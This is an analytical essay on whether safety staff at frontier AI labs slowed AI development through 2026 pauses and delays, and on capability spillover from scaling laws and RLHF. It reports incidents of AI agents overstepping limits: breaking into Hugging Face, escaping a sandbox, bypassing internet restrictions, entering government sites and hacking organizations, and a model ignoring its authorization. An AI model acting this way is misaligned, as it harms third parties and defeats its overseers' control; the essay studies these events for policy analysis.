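The events of 2026 partly support the doubt about access. Coxon's warning carried weight despite his short time at Anthropic, because of where he had worked and what his colleagues believed. But he did not reveal a hidden danger. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, though he worried that competition would eventually force it to "cut corners". Some safety staff at OpenAI had a closer view of a serious incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports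 that two of the three researchers the company dismissed in October had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. But the attack had already happened, so their work was not the early warning that the plan depends on.

The claim that a whistleblower gets only one chance seems too strong as a general rule. Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly about extinction without resigning, and more than 800 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. But the companies approved of the statement, and Hubinger and Marks revealed nothing confidential. The three safety researchers at OpenAI took more risks in their work with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had written that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI later dismissed all three. Whatever OpenAI's real reason was, other employees may now think they have only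 one chance.

Coxon got the public's attention without decisive proof, which counts against the third doubt. But he may have needed the Hugging Face attack to do so. Readers already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and his warning fitted that event. An employee who noticed a less visible danger, such as a model that was becoming harder to monitor, would have to explain more. That employee would also need something more specific than attention, such as a decision to stop a particular training run in time.

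## Delays and pauses, and whether insiders caused them

Frontier companies have sometimes held back a finished model or stopped training one, and supporters of the inside strategy can point to these delays as evidence that it works. A delay supports their case only if it slowed AI progress itself and the company would probably not have delayed without safety-minded people inside.

### Which delays slow the frontier

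When a company delays releasing a finished model, its researchers can still use it and keep training the next one, so frontier development hardly slows. A long delay may indirectly slow it somewhat, because the company earns less money to spend on chips and rivals have less to imitate.

Delaying internal use of a new model keeps it from the company's own researchers, which matters more now that AI models do much of the work of building their successors. If the new model would let researchers work twice as fast, then during a 14-day wait they do work that would have taken 7 days with it, so they lose 7 days. In general, a wait of *w* days sets research back by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is the factor by which the new model speeds up research. If the new model makes research only 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets it back by less than 3 days.

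Delaying a training run slows the frontier most directly, because the more capable model does not exist until later. A delay in pretraining postpones the new base model. Pausing reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, holds up improvements to a base model the company already has. Neither kind of delay slows the frontier much if the company is well behind its rivals.

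### The documented cases

| What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Evidence that safety-minded insiders made the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of the full GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to November 2019 | Possible misuse for fake news and spam | Good: staff worried about misuse helped plan it, and no outside event forced it |
| Release of the first Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Safety research first, and reluctance to show off new capabilities | Good, but the founders made the decision |
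| Release of GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 to March 2023 | Testing and safety training | Mixed: the same months improved the product |
| Some reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | Two weeks in August 2026, longer for the largest planned run | Security and alignment | Weak: it followed the Hugging Face attack |
| Higher-risk training environments (Anthropic) | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Better alignment and security | Weak: Anthropic had just found breaches by its own models |
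| Training and evaluation of the most capable models (OpenAI) | From September 2026, end unclear | Safety and security work | Weak: it followed new breaches |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Open-ended from September 2026 | Unauthorized behavior | Fair: researchers reportedly raised the concerns |
| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | At least six weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | Higher standards of security and alignment | Fair for the chief executive, unknown for staff |
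| Use of new models in capabilities research (Anthropic) | 14 days per model | Slower self-improvement | Fair for the chief executive, unknown for staff |
| Full internal use of one model (Anthropic) | Length undisclosed, 2026 | Testing | Unknown |
| General release of some advanced models (Anthropic) | Open-ended from late 2026 | The models fell short of its standards | Unknown |

Five of these cases delayed a release, four held up training, and two limited a company's own use of its models. All the known pauses in training date from 2026, when the companies were also under several other pressures to pause.

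### Three early decisions

GPT-2 is a fairly clear case of staff concern changing a release. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of the model because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage helped write the original announcement, and no accident or law had forced the company to hold the model back. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt, but OpenAI could have got the publicity without nine months of staged releases and studies of misuse.

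The delay still did little to slow the field. OpenAI had described how the model worked, and two students at Brown University trained a similar one and released it that August, before OpenAI released its own.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and released it the following March. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company said it chose to use the model for safety research first and waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Waiting went against its commercial interest, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and took a market that Claude might have opened. The decision is good evidence that safety-minded founders can make a company wait, but it is less useful for judging what a safety researcher can get from a chief executive who disagrees. An earlier release might have started the investment boom a few months sooner,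 though ChatGPT soon started it anyway.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer, and more than 50 outside experts helped test it. Some of that work would have happened at any company, because customers also want a model that follows instructions and gets its facts right. Somebody inside OpenAI also managed to get the company to study how the launch might speed up the AI race. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not delay the release in response, and it published the finding when it launched the model.

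Amodei says Anthropic made a similar sacrifice in 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, he wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off system meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources toward safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, likewise attributed the slowdown to security and alignment concerns. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run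 on hold until August 28.

The attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents is probably the main reason for this pause. Executives had reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings about poor monitoring months earlier, and the company acted on such warnings only after the attack. Safety staff may well have decided what to fix during the two weeks, but almost any management would have wanted to pause and make fixes after such an attack.

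OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September after further breaches. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes two of them. An agent training on a search task found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents also got into government websites without permission.

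It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. In a November 30 statement summarized in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI described the pause in the past tense and said it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The past tense could mean that the pause is over or only that it began in September. Webtekno reported after the statement that the pause's status was still uncertain. A week earlier, OpenAI had published measurements of a model called GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, but it gave no training dates, so both could predate the pause.

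Other causes may have made it easier to stop. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked Altman's interest in a joint slowdown to widely shared warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures about the breaches. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage may be able to serve customers with some of the training chips left idle by a pause, which would make the pause cheaper, though no public evidence suggests that this was the motive.

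### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The evidence that safety researchers caused a delay is stronger for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on September 28 because its researchers had raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

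Executives had other reasons to agree. OpenAI had already had a summer of break-ins, and releasing a model that caused another would have been very damaging. Businesses also don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. But executives could act on these reasons only once they knew this model had a problem, and they learned that from the people who tested it. With weaker tests, OpenAI might have released the model and found out later. Within days of the decision, the company dismissed three other safety researchers, so the decision is poor evidence that it had become generally more open to their advice.

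OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Astra on its own computers after shelving the release. If its researchers kept using the model in their work, the decision protected the public from a faulty product but did very little to slow frontier AI development.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practices tasks, for several weeks in the summer of 2026. KTVU's timeline gives a likely reason. On July 30 the company announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Insiders did useful work in the review, but once Anthropic knew about the breaches, it had an obvious reason to pause.

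In the more important delay, Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January because it had decided that its alignment and security were not good enough for the next generation of models. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

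Amodei announced several related measures at the same time:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this period may grow. Safety and security research is exempt.
- The company held back the full internal use of one model. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* says it limited use while testing continued.
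- It paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, adds that the second group included some senior team leaders.

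Moving staff to safety work may slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks, because while there they are not building the next model or the one after it. The first group came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the team that runs finished models. The more than 100 people involved are about 2 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees, but a larger share of those who build models.

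Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident caused the delay. He seems to have meant incidents at Anthropic, because OpenAI's accident had clearly affected him. In September he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, and said every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

The order of events rules out some other explanations for the delay. Anthropic disclosed it in the share prospectus it filed on October 26. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus as saying that the company had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. The delay therefore came before the stock market listing on November 19 and before the evaluator METR published its estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

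Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Anthropic has good business reasons to protect its most valuable model from theft, and the new security measures also keep its research methods from competitors. The prospectus gave theft as the reason, while Amodei later gave both theft and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of his essay. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

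No one outside Anthropic can fully verify the delay, because the company set the original date and decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

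How much credit insiders deserve for the pretraining delay depends on whether Amodei counts as one. He worried about AI risk long before he ran a company, and he says this worry led to the founding of Anthropic. If he counts, the delay is some of the best evidence that the inside strategy can slow a training run. The evidence that ordinary safety staff caused the delay is much weaker, because Anthropic has published no account of who asked for it, who opposed it, or whether Amodei would have ordered it without the staff's advice.

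### How a company can make up lost time

A six-week delay at one company may delay its next model by less than six weeks, and the whole field by even less. Suppose a company starts a 12-week training run six weeks late. While it waits, more chips arrive and its researchers find better methods, which together shorten the run to nine weeks, so the model is only three weeks late.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports a note in which Amodei says Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. He expects them to make up for part of the delay, but far from all of it. Anthropic also kept selling improved products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

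Rivals can also gain ground during a delay. Amodei thinks six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is one month behind, a six-week delay lets that rival take the lead, and the field loses at most a month. The rival may then sell more, raise more money and train a larger model than it otherwise would have.

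A pause works better when rivals stop at about the same time. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI's safety problems had slowed the company that autumn about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If so, neither company gained much on the other, but both gave other developers a chance to catch up. OpenAI said in its November 30 statement that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

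### Amodei's plan and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed coordination to deal with this problem. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in building new AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to limit the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek an agreement with China.

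Amodei had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now learn more from studying them. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

In November he also proposed an American law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model, accept independent tests and evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build more capable ones. It would let regulators block training or deployment if a company's safeguards had not kept up with its models. If a new model doubled the speed of research, this wait would set a company back 30 to 45 days per model, compared with 7 days under Anthropic's own rule.

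Amodei still considers a full pause neither possible nor desirable. He wants the benefits of AI, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes Anthropic can build it safely. He says the company would stop if it no longer believed this.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees with Dario's essay mainly about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an American slowdown cannot be enough. He favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would support restarting development but going as slowly as possible without losing.

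Which of them is right depends largely on how hard alignment is. If a year or two of work on today's models would solve most of the problem, Amodei's plan could provide enough time. If the work takes ten years, six-week delays are useful mainly as practice for much longer ones.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so if he still opposed it, his real reasons would have to be AI's benefits and his confidence in building it safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei has not explained that confidence, and he does not see why Anthropic would notice in time if it was wrong.

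### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that everyone decide when to slow down by using limits based on how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. It is the average, over all the tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

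According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in writing. A later model that scored about 0.76 began answering mathematical questions that had been open for years. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

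He wants companies to agree on a score they will not go below until they can monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. He thinks this is urgent because AI could begin making many basic discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. *People must remain in control of the future*, the November 30 statement by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, endorsed the general idea of limits that change as safety methods improve.

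A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same number of chips. A limit on computing power would miss that improvement, but a limit on perplexity would catch it if perplexity is a good measure of the model. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, because rivals can now see how far it has got. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually keep such figures secret and that no comparable scores from other labs are available.

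The measure has serious problems, though. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's scores come from a snapshot of its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also does not measure improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed all of that progress.

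OpenAI has not named a first limit, and Webtekno points out that Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce one, so the plan has not delayed any model so far. A company that accepted a limit would also need to trust its rivals to report their scores honestly, which outside evaluators with enough access might be able to check.

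## Safety research that made AI more capable

Pauses can slow AI development, but safety staff may also speed it up if their work makes AI more capable. This effect is called capability spillover. It is direct when a method that makes a model safer also makes it better at other tasks, and indirect when a safety project produces something so impressive or useful that other people invest more in AI.

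The size of a spillover depends on when somebody else would have produced the same gain. If a safety team publishes a training method in 2020 that a product team would have found in 2021, the safety team has brought the method forward by a year, but it is not responsible for all of the method's later effects.

Anthropic has said it wants to "differentially accelerate" safety work, so that safety advances more than capability does. That goal allows for safety research that also makes AI somewhat more capable. Critics argue that two projects from OpenAI's early safety teams, scaling laws and RLHF, increased capability far too much.

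### What the scaling laws state

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used text from the web to train language models of many sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen, where a lower loss means better predictions. Loss is the same quantity as the log-perplexity that OpenAI proposed in 2026 as a basis for speed limits.

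"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a language model's loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computing power. Making the network deep and narrow or shallow and wide changed the loss by only a few percent if the number of parameters stayed the same.

When a model has plenty of data and training time, its loss *L* follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

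*L* = (88 trillion / *N*)^0.076

The constant of 88 trillion comes from fitting the formula to the results and has no deeper meaning. Similar formulas hold for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

Because these exponents are small, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 percent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computing power. But a company could now estimate a larger model's loss before paying for the chips to train it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was ending at the largest sizes they tried, though they noted that it must eventually flatten.

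They also worked out how to divide additional computing power between model size and data. The best model size grew with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.73, and the amount of data with an exponent of 0.27. By this rule, a lab with ten times the computing power should train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind researchers revised the advice in 2022, when they found that data should grow about as fast as model size.

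### How they justified GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. The formula predicts that such an increase, with enough data, would cut the loss from about 2.3 to 1.6. The model would then typically give the correct next token a probability of about 20 percent, up from about 10 percent.

A lower loss does not show which tasks a model will be able to do. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) connected loss to task performance in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They noted that language models had recently grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters and had improved at each step. They cited the scaling study as evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale, and thought it plausible that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in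 its prompt without further training, would improve in the same way.

They trained GPT-3 to test this idea, and it largely worked. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly without examples and 71.2 percent with them. The higher score matched or beat those of the best models trained specifically for the task that also answered from memory. GPT-3 did poorly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

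The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions is good evidence that the scaling laws mattered. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that "a giant language model should show continued gains" and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about the model and its data.

### Why a safety team studied scaling

Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei all worked on both papers and later helped found Anthropic. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, Amodei said "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that earlier models were not smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that the scaling work was done in the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help persuade people to take safety seriously. One of the founders also recalled a common worry at the time that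 a powerful AI might not understand human values at all. A language model would at least have to learn much of what people leave unsaid.

The founders said this years later, in their own company's video, but there is earlier evidence for the RLHF motive. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

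"The whole reason" is still too strong. Hao reports that Amodei also urged OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to give the company lead time over less careful developers. He had come to think scaling language models was perhaps the fastest path to AGI. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues doubted it would work, and others preferred to scale more gradually. OpenAI's other leaders backed him for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible.

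Forecasting AI progress for safety reasons can also speed it up. If researchers show that larger models will predictably be better, they give governments a reason to prepare, but they also give companies a reason to build larger models. When the safety team published its forecast in January 2020, every competitor that could afford the chips could use it. Keeping the result private would have avoided that but done little to convince outsiders that powerful AI might arrive soon.

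### Who built GPT

Safety staff were only some of the people behind GPT. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network GPT uses, in 2017. OpenAI researcher Alec Radford then showed with the first GPT, which was not a safety project, that training a transformer to predict ordinary text gave it useful skills. Brown and colleagues also credit Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in a prompt.

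Safety-minded staff had more than a minor role in GPT-3. Amodei "designed and led the research", according to the paper's list of contributions. The paper has 31 authors, and some of them wrote faster code for the chips, kept the computing clusters running or divided the model among many machines. Sutskever had also argued early on for scaling models of this kind.

The trend in model size gives a rough idea of how much time they saved. OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, and a year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion. If models had kept growing elevenfold each year, someone would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did.

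The trend might have stalled, though, because each step cost much more than the last. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, could not persuade the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, even after GPT-3 came out. Meta's leaders were not interested, and the big Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many. DeepMind did put more resources into language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, had joined DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo in favor of scaling.

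GPT-2 may also have sped up AI development by helping OpenAI get funding from Microsoft. Bill Gates was the main skeptic at Microsoft about investing in OpenAI. In April 2019, according to Hao, OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarize documents, and he dropped his opposition. Microsoft then invested $1 billion, much of which OpenAI spent on Microsoft's computers. Amodei and other safety researchers had helped scale up GPT-2, so part of this money was an indirect result of their work. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but that guess covers the whole company, including its founders' fundraising and Radford's research.

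### How RLHF works

RLHF has three steps:

1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a score. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent.
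3. The original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began, because it might otherwise find odd answers that please the reward model but not people.

Chatbot developers usually add a preliminary step called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Much of the dispute over RLHF is about how well this step would have worked alone.

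The reward model saves a lot of human effort because people need to judge only a small sample of what the model being trained does. Paul Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others published the method in 2017, after using it to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the programs did. In one task, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in code.

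### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his RLHF work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistants, to evaluate what a model does and train it to do things they rate highly. He always expected simple versions to fail, because people might be unable to tell whether an action will turn out badly, and a model could behave well in training and then act against them later. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training with human evaluations was too expensive. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that researchers could work on its deeper flaws.

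The next step was to have AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right. Christiano planned to apply RLHF to language models in 2018 as a basis for such methods, but the team didn't finish its first language project until 2019. A later paper made the technique good enough for products, and some team members began applying it at OpenAI. Ryan Lowe eventually led that work, which became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the team.

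RLHF therefore moved directly from a safety team into a product. It was also less useful for Christiano's purpose than he had hoped. He concedes that most follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than those they needed. The objection he finds most compelling is that safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent those years on ideas that work at smaller scale.

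### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

GPT-3 predicted text, so a person who gave it an instruction might get back a list of similar instructions. OpenAI made InstructGPT in early 2022 by training versions of GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model had no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was more useful to people who wanted it to follow instructions. RLHF is therefore a clear case of spillover from safety research to capabilities.

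ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with similar methods, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, and released it on a free, simple chat page. Reuters reported a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### The $10 billion estimate

In his essay, published less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other quick fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He also thought that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it.

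Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and later attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF.

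Habryka also said that OpenAI took a year and a half to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and that Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up RLHF in that time. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument that nobody else was in a hurry. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot it trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. Sparrow is not a fully independent case either, since Irving was one of its leading researchers.

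Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he is right, the launch only brought the investment boom forward by months.

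### How $10 billion became one or two weeks

Asked how he got to $10 billion, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on how well AI products did, so $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that amount to reach $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the most successful AI product.

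Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of investment. On Habryka's broad one, $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent, and he was probably happy to agree with it. He guessed that such an increase could bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. Habryka thought money that followed ChatGPT was aimed at AGI more directly than most AI spending, and so counted for three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse. The two men ended up with these estimates:

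| What made the difference | How much sooner AGI might come | Who estimated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | One to two weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | About 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |

Christiano did not explain how he converted investment into weeks, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. If investment doubles every year, a 2 percent increase means it reaches any given level about 10 days sooner, and a 5 percent increase about 26 days sooner. If half of AI progress depends on spending, AGI comes 5 to 13 days sooner. If investment grows by only 25 percent a year, AGI comes about two to six weeks sooner under the same assumption. The result depends heavily on how fast investment would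 have grown without ChatGPT.

The estimate also depends on what counts as AI investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would have been 20 percent of that. But Habryka had derived the $10 billion partly from his larger total, so a smaller total would also reduce that figure.

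None of the estimates in the table is for RLHF alone. Its spillover should be measured against what would have happened if OpenAI's safety researchers had never developed it. Without their work, OpenAI might have released a worse chatbot, or a similar one later. Christiano thought John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without the safety team. *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), a podcast interview, also introduces Schulman as the leader of ChatGPT's creation. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because Schulman liked making useful things. Schulman said he wanted to focus more on alignment when he left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Habryka was therefore probably right about his concern for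 safety, but this does not show that Schulman would have given up a promising method.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

The two sides' best direct evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models released in 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter had tried conversing with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly superior.

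The models in this comparison may have learned from different data, so RLHF may not explain the whole difference. The supervised model was also trained to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison therefore measures what reinforcement learning added to training that already used human feedback, and cannot establish how well OpenAI would have done without that feedback.

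Average quality may also be the wrong measure. Habryka thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said offensive or embarrassing things, and that RLHF gave companies finer control over this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users after its release in February 2023. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that supervised training could not produce a viable product. Another commenter replied that Sydney kept repeating itself, while older models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

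### What happened after the argument

Later events have mostly supported Habryka's view of ChatGPT. After hearing how many users it had, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. Google declared a "code red", and Hao reports that Meta changed course after ChatGPT and that Chinese companies began funding giant models in earnest. She concludes that even Silicon Valley companies and investors did not put such large sums into scaling until ChatGPT appeared. But Christiano's reply still applies, because GPT-4 might have had the same effect a few months later.

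The evidence on RLHF is more evenly divided. Every leading company came to use it or a close variant, which suggests that supervised training alone was not quite good enough. But they adopted it quickly, which suggests that they could have developed it themselves once they wanted to sell chatbots. Mowshowitz's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that training after pretraining has become much more important since 2022. Much of this newer training rewards correct solutions rather than answers people like, so RLHF accounts for only part of it. Still, RLHF gave companies early practice in applying reinforcement learning to large language models, a benefit that neither Habryka nor Christiano counted.

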